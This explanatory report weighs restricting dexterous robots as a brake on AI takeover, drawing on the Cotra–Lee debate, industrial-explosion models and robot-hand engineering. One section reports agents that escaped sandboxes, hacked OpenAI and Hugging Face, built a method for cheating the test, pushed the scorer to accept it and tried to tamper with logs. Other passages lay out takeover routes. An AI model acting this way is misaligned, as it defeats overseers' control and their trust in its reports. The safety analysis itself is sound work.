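# Restricting robotics to slow AI risk, and the limits of controlling hardware

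## The proposal and what a restriction could mean

One proposal for slowing AI risk is for governments to restrict robotics, the machines through which AI systems could act on the physical world, and so keep those systems dependent on people. "AI risk" here mostly means the danger that AI systems more capable than humans will come to pursue goals that conflict with human ones, and push people aside or kill them. AI systems are software running on chips in data centres. The chips fail, and the data centres need electricity from power lines that have to be repaired. So far, people usually do this work because robots are bad at most of it.

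### A ban on dexterous robots

A reader of Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind the newsletter Understanding AI, gave one of the plainest statements of the idea. Lee had written an article against "fast takeoff", a scenario in which an AI system quickly outgrows human control and takes over the world. He argued that intelligence alone doesn't supply manpower, infrastructure or natural resources. He also pointed out that hardly any robots were agile enough to repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

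In the comments beneath the article, where other readers link to news stories from March and April 2023, this reader proposed a policy based on the last observation. The reader thought the gap in dexterity was about to close, so maybe a ban on such robots deserved serious discussion: "Let's just make sure the computers still need us to maintain them." The ban would cover humanoid robots and any others that can do physical work only humans can do now.

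The reader defended the ban partly out of fear of a takeover, but also on "good old Luddite grounds", saying it could steady the labour market in the short run and make for a more fulfilling bodily life later on. If rogue nations built dexterous robots for their armies anyway, the reader argued, everyone else could destroy them with big, clunky robots, which would stay legal because they couldn't fully maintain themselves or each other. This argument looks weak, because a state with dexterous robots might never send them into combat. It could use them in its factories instead and out-produce its rivals.

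Another commenter thought that, instead of a full ban, it would be enough to require an on-site operator to control every repair robot and to prohibit control via the internet. One operator could run up to ten robots, so they would still be economical, and a human would stay in the loop. Only an officer could control police and military robots.

The proposer replied that a rule makes no difference to the takeover scenario unless it holds worldwide, and that breaches have to be easy to spot because there would be a lot of money in breaking it. An inspector can't easily tell whether a robot has a wireless connection, but can more easily tell whether it has human-level dexterity. The milder rule would be enough if humanity were completely united behind it, but without that unity, the majority needs a rule it can enforce against a minority looking for an advantage. The proposer admitted that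 the ban would have a huge economic cost but still thought the benefits might be worth it.

The point about wireless links seems right, since a radio module is small and an owner can add one after the inspection. But dexterity is harder to see than the proposer suggests. An inspector can count fingers, joints and motors, but skill also depends on the control software, and a software update may let a hand drive a screw that it fumbled the day before. A workable rule would therefore have to limit hardware, and it would cover some hands whose software is still useless. Inspectors would also need access to the building where the robot is, which a state that intends to cheat has good reason to refuse.

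Another commenter in the thread read Lee as proposing that humans keep control of the physical world, and called that a roadblock to progress. This commenter preferred alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, but granted that it might not succeed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in September 2025 that human-like manipulation is what makes humanoid robots worth building at all, economically and technically, and the people building them agree. A dexterity ban would therefore take away the most valuable thing about these machines, and it would do the most harm in countries that hope robots will do farm and factory work as their working-age populations shrink. The value of dexterity would also give people a reason to break the ban.

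### Butler's containment treaty

In June 2025, Christopher Butler's *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross* reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Butler was responding to *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast by the AI Futures Project. The forecast follows AI development through 2027 and then splits into two trajectories that run to 2030, one in which strong government oversight leaves humans in control and another in which an international arms race ends in extinction.

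Butler thinks the forecast relies on two assumptions. The first is that private financial interests will keep setting public policy, which he finds believable because he already sees it happening. The second, which he calls the "linchpin" of the forecast, is an uncontrolled population of AI-driven robots. He believes people can still prevent this, but argues that an AI with bodies could replicate in a way nobody could stop.

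He proposes an international treaty, which he considers more urgent than any climate accord. It would cover robots, but it would also keep AI out of electricity grids, air traffic control, water systems, weapons, nuclear facilities, satellites and communications, and stop AI from operating aircraft and ships. Self-driving cars would come under special new rules. His concern about robots extends beyond walking machines to the fixed arms on car assembly lines, if humans don't fully control them.

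Butler would not need such a long list, which includes keeping AI away from the power grid, if he thought that AI without robots was harmless. He therefore sees a restriction on robots as necessary but far from sufficient, whereas the commenter hoped that one rule about dexterity would provide most of the protection.

They also differ on which robots to restrict. The commenter's criterion is how dexterous a robot is, and Butler's is who controls it. The commenter's rule would allow a clumsy factory arm run by an AI system but restrict a very dexterous hand that a surgeon steers from the next room, and Butler's would do the reverse. Butler's criterion is closer to the danger he describes, but it has the enforcement problem that the commenter was trying to avoid, because who controls a robot depends on its software and connections.

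Cory Doctorow, the novelist and technology writer, raised this difficulty long before either of them in Craphound's *why i dont believe in robots* (2014), a post on his own site that introduced his newspaper column on why nobody can regulate robots. He treats a robot as a machine like a sewing machine or a car, and thinks the most important thing about it is the code it runs, which people can copy without limit. If he's right, a law about robots tends to become a law about computers, and the claim that robots are easier to regulate than software is much weaker. His objection applies less to a limit on the mechanical hand itself, since nobody can copy a gearbox by downloading it.

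### Four links

In this report, a dexterous hand is a robot hand that can grasp, turn and adjust varied objects roughly as a human hand does. The term covers a hand that can pick a loose screw out of a tray, roll it between its fingertips and start it in a threaded hole, but not a gripper that repeatedly closes on the same car part.

With that definition, the case for a restriction comes down to four claims, and it needs all of them:

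1. Dangerous AI needs robots. Without them it can't do its worst, or can't survive having done it.
2. Robots need better hands. The hand is what keeps robots out of the jobs people now do for AI systems, or at least a large part of what does.
3. The restriction stops the work on better hands. It has to reach the people who would actually have done the work.
4. Nobody does the work instead. That covers foreign companies, military programmes, amateurs and the AI systems themselves.

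Someone who gave each of the four claims a 70 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument 24 percent. This calculation is only an illustration, because the claims aren't independent (a ban that stops work at home may push it abroad). The last two are also matters of degree, since a restriction that eventually fails may still have delayed its opponents by five years.

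The commenter took the first claim largely from Lee's article and spent the most effort on the third. The comment has only one sentence on rogue nations, which mentions clunky robots. Butler argues for the first claim at length and relies on the treaty for the rest. Neither considers that AI systems might design the hands, which is odd given how capable both expect those systems to become.

A restriction based on the second claim could target the wrong thing. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Lee returned to the question of AI's dependence on people with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Cotra uses "self-sufficient AI" to mean AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour. The two disagree about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra leans towards seeing the AI that controls them as the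 bigger bottleneck. Lee thinks their bodies, especially the hands, are nowhere near good enough, and he also cites energy use, reliability and the cost of repair. If Cotra is right, a limit on mechanical hands would leave ordinary AI research free to keep working on the main obstacle.

### What a government could restrict

"Restricting robotics" could mean at least six different policies, and they fail in different ways.

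- Research funding. A government can stop paying for work on robot hands. This is simple and needs no inspectors, but companies and foreign funders can carry on.
- Publication. It can forbid or delay the release of designs, training data and control software. The timing is unforgiving, because a file that people have already copied is beyond recall.
- Manufacture. It can ban the making of dexterous hands or require a licence for it. This reaches private money as well as public, and it's the closest fit to the commenter's proposal. It also needs a legal definition of dexterity and access to workshops.
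- Export. An export control is a legal rule that requires a licence for sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or forbids it outright. Makers at home stay free to build and improve the product.
- Import. A government can keep foreign robots out of its own market. Foreign makers lose customers, but domestic makers lose competitors and may well build more, so an import ban on its own needn't reduce the number of robots in the world.
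- Use. It can let the machines exist and limit where and how people run them. The on-site operator rule is of this kind, and so is most of Butler's treaty.

Brooks makes a good argument for rules on use in an essay that touches on autonomous weapons. He calls it futile to ban AI in weapons systems, since engineers could build small killer drones without anything practitioners would call AI. He argues that anyone who dislikes what the weapons do should work to ban those actions, rather than the interchangeable technologies that are only one way of carrying them out. The same reasoning would favour rules about robots in power stations over rules about finger joints.

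A rule on use works poorly in the takeover scenario, though, because it relies on people's fear of fines and prison. The capable machines would still exist, and an AI system that had escaped human control would have no reason to obey the rule. For that scenario, a restriction has to prevent such machines from existing, or at least limit their number.

Three more terms come up when governments try to restrict a technology. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military or dangerous uses. Dexterous robot hands are a strong example, since hands that can assemble a washing machine could probably assemble a weapon. Technology denial is a policy of keeping a technology from a country or group, by export controls or other means. Diffusion is the spread of a technology to new makers and users by trade, copying, publication or independent invention, and it makes denial harder.

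Denial in this sense is a more modest aim than the commenter's. A state that denies a technology to a rival normally keeps it for itself, goes on improving it and profits from the lead. Under a ban on dexterous robots, the state would have to give up the technology too. That is harder to win domestic support for, but it would leave fewer working products abroad for anyone to buy, take apart and copy.

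### Later capabilities or later reach

"Slowing AI risk" is also ambiguous. It can mean that AI systems acquire dangerous capabilities later, such as the ability to plan a long campaign or design a weapon. It can also mean that they acquire those capabilities just as soon but become able to act directly in the physical world later, because they still depend on people for manual work.

A restriction on robots works almost entirely in the second way. Developers train language models with chips, electricity, data and engineers, and no step requires a robot. A restriction could cause the first kind of delay only indirectly, through the supply of chips. In her debate with Lee, Cotra argues that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for much of the industry, isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. She thinks robots trained to do the physical work in chip factories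 would help raise output. Lee is doubtful because he suspects the factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and are short of expertise that nobody has managed to write down. If Cotra is right, restricting robots would also slow the growth of computing power, and therefore of AI capabilities, though nobody knows by how much.

Delaying AI's physical reach could be worthwhile even for someone who doesn't expect a takeover. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) expects people to see any new security risks coming long before they arrive. He still thinks they should worry about catastrophic risk from AI and robotics, because these systems affect the world directly and physically and are vulnerable to "class breaks", flaws that let an attacker into every system of the same type at once. If there were fewer capable robots, an attacker would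 have fewer to seize. But cars and delivery machines are vulnerable to the same kind of attack, and a restriction on robotic hands wouldn't cover most of them.

A year of delay in capabilities is worth more than a year of delay in reach, because AI systems keep getting stronger while only their reach is delayed. If AI gets capable robots in 2040 instead of 2035, the AI that gets them will be more capable. Those five years are still useful if people spend them on alignment, or if needing human labour restrains an AI system in the meantime.

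## Whether a dangerous AI would need robots

The best argument that a dangerous AI would need robots is about maintenance. Without robots to replace them, an AI system that killed the people who run its mines, power plants and chip factories would soon stop running. Cotra made this argument in a January 2026 newsletter essay. She was looking for something more concrete to forecast than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work.

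Cotra's milestone is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could keep itself going if every human dropped dead. Her definition covers the software, the chips it runs on, the industries that make and power those chips, and the robots that run the industries, so intelligence alone isn't enough. An AI system might be able to run a power station through robots, but if people had kept that job and nobody had built the robots, it could struggle to build them in time after the people were gone. Cotra allows that it might find a creative solution.

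A restriction on robotics would be meant to keep this gap open. Cotra doubts that it will stay open for long without one. Once the systems are capable enough, she expects regulation, culture and physical obstacles to delay adoption within the AI industry by a couple of years at most, because the industry is lightly regulated and already automates as much of its own work as it can. But she was considering ordinary obstacles, and a law written specifically to keep robots out might delay adoption longer.

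### The work that keeps AI running

Just maintaining the infrastructure that AI systems run on takes a lot of labour. Cotra compares this upkeep to the way a body fights decay. Power plants, grid equipment and the buildings that house the chips all need repair and eventually replacement. With hardware like today's, AI systems would need large numbers of robots to do this work.

To grow, the systems could at first make extra copies without new hardware, by writing more efficient code or by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Once those gains ran out, people or machines would have to mine quartz pure enough for semiconductors, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines (which print patterns using light), and build huge data centers and new power sources for the finished chips. In the longer term, the systems would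 also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own factories and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

Each step also has suppliers, which have suppliers of their own. When Cotra and Lee debated the subject, their moderator, Clara Collier, said she found it hard to separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy. Companies have a strong reason to automate a chip factory, but less reason to automate every small firm upstream of it. Cotra pointed to general-purpose robots in response. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training, without a separate project for each, and she expects much of physical work to be automated similarly.

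Cotra's essay argues that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would not survive either. She also calls it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control of it while people still did key physical jobs. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, cites her for a broader claim, that self-sufficiency is a prerequisite for any durable AI takeover.

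An AI system might hold power for a long time without robots. Rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled, and plenty of them lasted for decades. An AI system that controlled the money, the communications and the police could probably keep miners working. Robots would make its position much safer, because people could not remove it from power through strikes or sabotage.

A team at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reached a similar condition for extinction using a different method. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes how he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded that launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors.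 Engineered disease looked like a more plausible cause of extinction, but a germ that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team also thought that mass-producing certain very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, if an AI somehow hid the production from international monitoring.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to win human help and stay hidden, and the ability to carry on without people. It would need the last because, after killing most people, it would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves, and the society that supplied its electricity would have collapsed.

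### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within 10 years, and she writes in her essay that it might happen within five. Lee sees less than a 10 percent chance of it within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree less about intelligence than one would guess from those numbers. As Cotra recalled during the debate, Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he thought it would lack the bodies. His pessimism about robots comes from years of reporting on machines that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the delivery company Starship brought people lunch. They worked fine, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere.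 The company has since grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but his best guess is some mixture of reliability problems, repair work and thin profits.

He expects something similar with humanoid robots. Even after a prototype has all the relevant human abilities, he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion machines that are cheap and easy to repair. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor won't replace many workers. Cotra asked whether he would accept a simple extrapolation once good robots existed and production was doubling every year. He agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production is under way, but said reliability doesn't improve predictably. Waymo, the self-driving car company, had software that handled 99 percent of situations a decade ago, but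 it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent.

Lee also suspects that chip factories depend on unwritten expertise. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people know things like which setting stops a particular machine from malfunctioning. AI systems that had lost their human workers would be in the same position. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of that knowledge, because automating those jobs is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable system could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. The second reply assumes that the factory can run badly for a while without the AI running out of chips. That depends on how many spare chips the AI has, which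 neither Lee nor Cotra discussed.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and Lee didn't object. Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain and track how the number changes. The figure matters a great deal for the case for restricting robots, more than the date of full self-sufficiency does.

An AI system that turned on humanity while it still needed tens of millions of workers would depend on a whole civilisation to keep cooperating. Cotra points out that if it needed only a few thousand, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. Eight thousand people are about one in a million of the world's population. Most of the protection that human labour provides could therefore disappear well before robots can do everything a person can. A restriction that reserved the last few thousand jobs for humans would technically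 prevent AI from becoming self-sufficient, but it would do very little to prevent a takeover.

Cotra suggested that such a stage might involve a thousand or so unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI system told them what to do. Lee agreed that an AI-run society like this was possible in theory, perhaps a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people and hoped they wouldn't put up with it. He thought it would take so many because the work is spread all over the world. Somebody has to be at the mine in Chile when the machine there jams, and somebody else has to climb the telephone pole or crawl under the floor to reconnect a fibre cable. Even if robots do 99 percent of each job, people are still needed in all those places for the remaining 1 percent. Lee's point about geography seems stronger than his hope that people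 would refuse, since delivery drivers already take most of their instructions from an app in return for wages.

In a later piece for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divided progress toward self-sufficiency into stages by asking how much an industry's output would fall if all its human workers disappeared. In every major industry so far, it would fall by 100 percent. Tractors make farms far more productive, for example, but they can't bring in a harvest on their own. In her terms, machines reach "adequacy" when they can first keep an industry running, however poorly, without people; "parity" when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people; and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left.

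She applies these stages separately to AI research and to AI production, meaning the chips, factories and power plants. She expects research to advance first. She wouldn't be totally shocked if AI had already reached adequacy there, and she thinks parity could follow a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than current ones need. Production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. If she's right about the order, the supply of capable machines is the last obstacle, which makes restricting robots sensible. It also means that the AI being restricted would by then be doing research better than people do.

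### The industrial explosion

The number of robots could grow very fast once robots can build robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines this possibility. According to Coefficient Giving's summary of their argument, the supply of human labour has historically been the main limit on industrial growth. If AI and robots can replace most skilled labour, that limit disappears, because automated factories can build more factories and robots can assemble more robots.

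Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the whole stock of machines could copy itself about once a year using current physical technology. In the third, very small machines could eventually replicate in days or weeks. The first stage needs no robots, so a government could ban every dexterous robot hand and still get a large industrial boom with AI in charge, although people would remain essential.

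Later work has strengthened the case for the second stage. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He found that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output roughly every year.

A made-up economy with a single product, called machinery, shows how the calculation works. Each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of machinery as inputs and *d* dollars to replace what wears out, and it takes a standing stock of *k* dollars of machinery to produce it. If nobody consumes anything, the remainder goes into new machinery, and the economy grows at the rate

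g = (1 − a − d) / k

With a = 0.5, d = 0.1 and k = 0.8, growth g is 0.5 a year, so output doubles every ln 2 / g = 1.4 years. Labour doesn't appear in the formula because the workers are now machines, which are counted in the stock.

A real economy has hundreds of products, so the three numbers become tables (A, D and K) with a row and a column for each industry, and output becomes a list x. The condition is then x = Ax + Dx + gKx, which means everything the industries produce goes into inputs, replacements or new capacity. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate such an economy can sustain. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a longer technical paper with 398 sectors, first assumes that labour is free, then adds complications one by one. The doubling times below, in years, follow from its growth rates.

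| Assumptions, each added to those above | Round-the-clock staffing with normal downtime | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Robots and computing have to be built | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Mining and energy cost more | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The second row assumes a robot body costs $30,000, but the loop would still run if robots were quite expensive. Making both the bodies and the computing ten times as expensive only lengthens the doubling time in the first column to 1.5 years, because robots are a small part of what an economy has to build.

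The calculation assumes full automation, which requires robots that work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that economists who forecast slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen, but treats that as a prediction about technology. The estimate therefore doesn't settle the disagreement between Cotra and Lee over whether good enough robots are coming. It is relevant to Lee's figure of 10 to 20 years from prototype to mass use. Binder also modelled the transition from today's economy, which has few robots and not enough machine tools to make them, and found that robot production could go from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Lee would presumably object that a model built from purchasing tables leaves out problems such as elbow motors that wear out after a week.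 The model does include depreciation, but at the rates of existing equipment.

Binder argues that production can still grow substantially if some jobs resist automation. If people still have to do one task in 20, he says, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks can do the remaining one. But the AI would still depend on people. Suppose 30 million people sustain AI today and machines take over 95 percent of their work, leaving enough for 1.5 million people. If the AI economy then grows 20-fold, it needs 30 million again. Until somebody automates the last tasks, growth increases the number of indispensable people, who could still bring the AI economy to a halt.

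A limit on robots would be much easier to enforce early. While there are only thousands of robots, a government has a manageable number of factories to watch. If it waits until robots are building more robots, it will be trying to catch up with a robot population that doubles every year or two, and ten doublings turn 10,000 robots into about 10 million.

### Self-sufficiency through biology

Robots might not be the only route to a self-sufficient industry. In the debate, Cotra raised the possibility that very intelligent AI systems could direct people and robots in laboratories until they produced something small, partly biological and able to copy itself. In her essay, she imagines that AI might eventually run on microscopic machines somewhat like bacteria, which would replicate within hours from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. Living things already do much of what a self-sufficient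 industry would have to do, since they repair themselves and build copies from common materials without a worldwide supply chain.

In a comment on *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader took the idea further and imagined growing a huge mass of small engineered creatures, then merging them into large "biorobots" that could build ordinary mines and factories. Fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days, and metamorphosis rearranges one kind of body into another. At one doubling every two days, a kilogram would in theory become a million tonnes in 60 days. But the creatures would need a million tonnes of food, and nobody knows how to merge them into a worker that can operate a crane.

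Lee thinks that enough intelligent AI would probably find a way to make this route work, but that it could take a different technological paradigm and decades of development. He compared the problem to flight. Engineers build aircraft that outperform birds in many respects, but they are nowhere close to building a machine that can land on a branch and fly as efficiently as a real bird.

There is no experimental evidence on how long any of this would take, so estimates depend on how much one expects from intelligence far beyond the human level. Cotra finds it hard to put the probability very low. If she's right, an AI could get around a ban on dexterous hands, at first using only laboratories and people willing to work in them. Automated laboratories would also help, and a rule about human-like hands would not cover their machines, which mostly move liquids between standard containers.

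### Harms that need no robots

An AI system may need to be self-sufficient to cause human extinction, but it can do a great deal of damage before then. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an older Cold Takes essay, Holden Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks everyone would be right to worry about them, and so should worry about AI systems without bodies. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year.

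In July 2026, a much smaller population of AI agents than the one in that thought experiment broke into a real company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing several models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible.

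METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), found an unapproved way to communicate. Within four hours they had a method for cheating on the whole test, called ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. METR counted over 70,000 messages and files and found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a notice from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF) that reproduces METR's text.

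Three investigators, including Cotra, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of only six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so their hacking is less surprising than it would be during an unrelated task. Still, the hack involved no robots, and coordination on this scale is a large part of what Karnofsky's argument requires.

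The agents' motive matters even more here. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI saw no malicious intent and thought the models were only trying to solve the evaluation. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. So the agents were trying to get a good score, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they considered their long-term survival or who would repair the servers afterwards.

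The laboratory evidence on biological misuse is more reassuring, though it's getting old. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were given practical tasks modelled on work with viruses. Some could use AI chatbots, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, which is no meaningful difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The best estimate from the pooled results was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people or helped them considerably.

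Most people in both groups failed, which suggests that novices find laboratory work hard wherever their instructions come from. This gives some support to the idea that the need for physical skill protects people from AI. But the models date from mid-2025, well behind those of late 2026, and the participants were novices. A trained biologist who wants to do harm already has the physical skill and might gain more from good advice. Coefficient Giving also warns that a robotic system able to run a biology laboratory by itself may be enough for a catastrophe, long before a robot army exists. Restricting robots could help with that danger if the restriction covered laboratory machines.

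An AI system can also get physical tasks done by persuading people to do them. Coefficient Giving notes that in several cases people came to believe an AI system was sentient, grew attached to it and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes. At least one such case led to a lawsuit that accuses an AI company of causing a death. These cases show that some people will act for an AI without pay. They don't show how many helpers a system could find if it looked for them, because these people seem to have more or less volunteered.

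Hiring people is easier, because they don't have to be loyal. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that earn money, for instance by trading on financial markets, and use it to get human allies to rent property and servers. Threats or promises of good treatment later might persuade the allies, but many of the people involved wouldn't need either. A technician who replaces a failed server doesn't usually ask who owns the data on it. This weakens the idea that humanity could stop AI by refusing to work. The tens of millions of people in Cotra's estimate would have to know that something was wrong and stop work together, and most of them don't know that they work for AI.

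Karnofsky's scenario does eventually need machines, however. His AI systems start with human helpers, then use their rented headquarters to build factories, robots and military equipment, or else develop weapons such as engineered diseases. This fits Cotra's suggestion that an AI system attempting a takeover would work towards greater self-sufficiency, and that people could watch for signs of it. If robots were scarce and their owners had to register them, an unexplained order for several thousand would be a pretty good sign of such an attempt.

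### What dependence on people restrains

Someone who favours restricting robots can reply that all these harms fall short of a lasting takeover. Hackers can cripple companies and an engineered disease could kill a great many people, but the survivors could rebuild, while AI systems without workers would eventually shut down. The worst outcome would still need robots or something equivalent. This constrains an AI system that plans far ahead and aims to survive, because it has a reason to keep people alive and the economy running, and to avoid attacks on the power grid that would also cut off its own data centres.

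Such a system also has a reason to behave well until the robots arrive. Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to spend most of their time waiting for a good opportunity while people make more of them. A longer wait gives researchers more time to discover what the systems want. But years of good behaviour from AI that still needs people wouldn't be strong evidence about how it will behave once it no longer needs them.

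Dependence on humans won't restrain an AI system that doesn't take its own survival into account, and the agents in the July intrusion look much more like that kind of system than like one that plots patiently. A system pursuing a test score or following a badly worded instruction could cause a disaster that destroyed its own power supply, because protecting the power supply wasn't part of the task.

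An AI's dependence on people doesn't restrain those who misuse it either. A terrorist group can use AI to plan an attack even if the AI can't produce its own hardware. Limits on robots could help against people who want power, but for a reason unrelated to self-sufficiency. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for the safety of AI in physical machines, point out that a coup has always needed soldiers willing to take part. In a sufficiently automated army, the number of people who have to agree could fall from thousands to a few at the top. But the machines that matter most for this are armed drones and vehicles, which don't need dexterous hands.

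## What holds robotic hands back

A restriction on dexterous hands makes sense only if hands are a large part of what keeps robots out of human jobs. Robots are bad at using hands, despite decades of research. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* traces the effort back to 1961, when a doctoral student at MIT got a computer-controlled arm and hand to stack blocks. The most common robot hand is still a design from the mid-1960s, the parallel-jaw gripper, whose two fingers move together and apart. According to Brooks, nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lived enough for industrial work.

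Roboticists disagree about what holds robotic hands back. Some blame the hand itself, and others blame the software that controls it or the data the software learns from.

### Motors, tendons and joints

A degree of freedom is an independent direction in which a joint or mechanism can move. A human finger has about four, because it bends at three joints and swings sideways at the knuckle. The thumb has about five, which makes 21 for the whole hand. A robot needs an actuator (the motor, with its gearing, that moves a joint) for nearly every degree of freedom, and a hand has very little room for motors.

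In Robonaut 2, a humanoid robot designed to work with human tools, NASA and General Motors dealt with this by moving the motors into the forearm. Sixteen finger actuators pull cords that run through the wrist like tendons. This keeps the fingers slim, but a cord can only pull, so a finger with three degrees of freedom needs at least four cords. The designers also simplified the fingers by making the last joint of each one follow the joint before it. The hand has 12 degrees of freedom. The Shadow hand, which many research laboratories use, has 20, according to the newsletter Droids.

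Tendons also stretch and wear out. Robonaut's first cords slowly lengthened under load until the actuators could no longer take up the slack. The designers switched to another fibre, wove in Teflon, made the cord 50 percent thicker and lubricated it. In tests, the new cord survived over a million cycles, about five times as many as before. A hand that closed once every ten seconds would reach a million cycles in under four months of continuous work. Brooks has written that a good general-purpose hand should last for millions of cycles.

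Other parts of a robot have these problems of space and wear too, but they are worst in the hand. Rob Knight, who designs robot hands, told Humanoid.guide that many teams build the rest of a humanoid and then stall at the hands, which he considers harder than all the earlier work combined.

### Why gears make light touch hard

Small electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force. Gears reduce the speed and increase the torque. With a gearbox of ratio N, the motor turns N times for each turn of the finger joint, and the torque at the joint is N times the motor's torque, ignoring friction.

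Unfortunately, the gearbox also magnifies the motor's inertia, its resistance to speeding up or slowing down. Suppose the spinning part of the motor, the rotor, has inertia J, and the joint has to accelerate at a rate α. The rotor then has to accelerate at Nα, which takes a motor torque of JNα. The gearbox multiplies torque by N on the way to the joint, so at the joint the rotor resists the movement with a torque of

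τ = N × JNα = N²Jα

A 100:1 gearbox therefore multiplies the rotor's inertia by 10,000.

The table compares three gear ratios for an imaginary finger, treated as a uniform rod. The finger is 8 cm long, weighs 50 grams and has a single joint at its base. Its motor has a rotor inertia of 10⁻⁷ kg m² and a torque of 0.005 newton-metres.

| Gear ratio | Rotor inertia at the joint, relative to the finger's own | Maximum force at the fingertip |
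|---|---|---|
| 1:1 (direct drive) | 0.001 times | 0.06 newtons |
| 10:1 | 0.09 times | 0.6 newtons |
| 100:1 | 9 times | 6 newtons |

With the 100:1 gearbox, the fingertip hits things like a loose weight of about 170 grams. Without the motor's contribution, it would act like a weight of 17 grams. If the fingertip moves at 20 cm per second and touches something that gives by a millimetre for every 10 newtons, the motor's contribution raises the peak force from 2.6 newtons to about 8. A soft fruit might survive the smaller force but not the larger one.

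Software can't easily prevent this, because the peak arrives about 6.5 milliseconds after contact. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second could miss the whole collision. *In good hands* (2024), an article from the Swiss university EPFL, says that everyday tasks such as steadying a slipping package can also require a response within milliseconds. It argues that AI, data and control theory won't be enough without hands that suit the task.

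Another problem is friction in the gears, which can absorb the force of a light touch before it reaches the motor. As a result, the motor's current gives the controller very little information about what the fingertip is pressing on.

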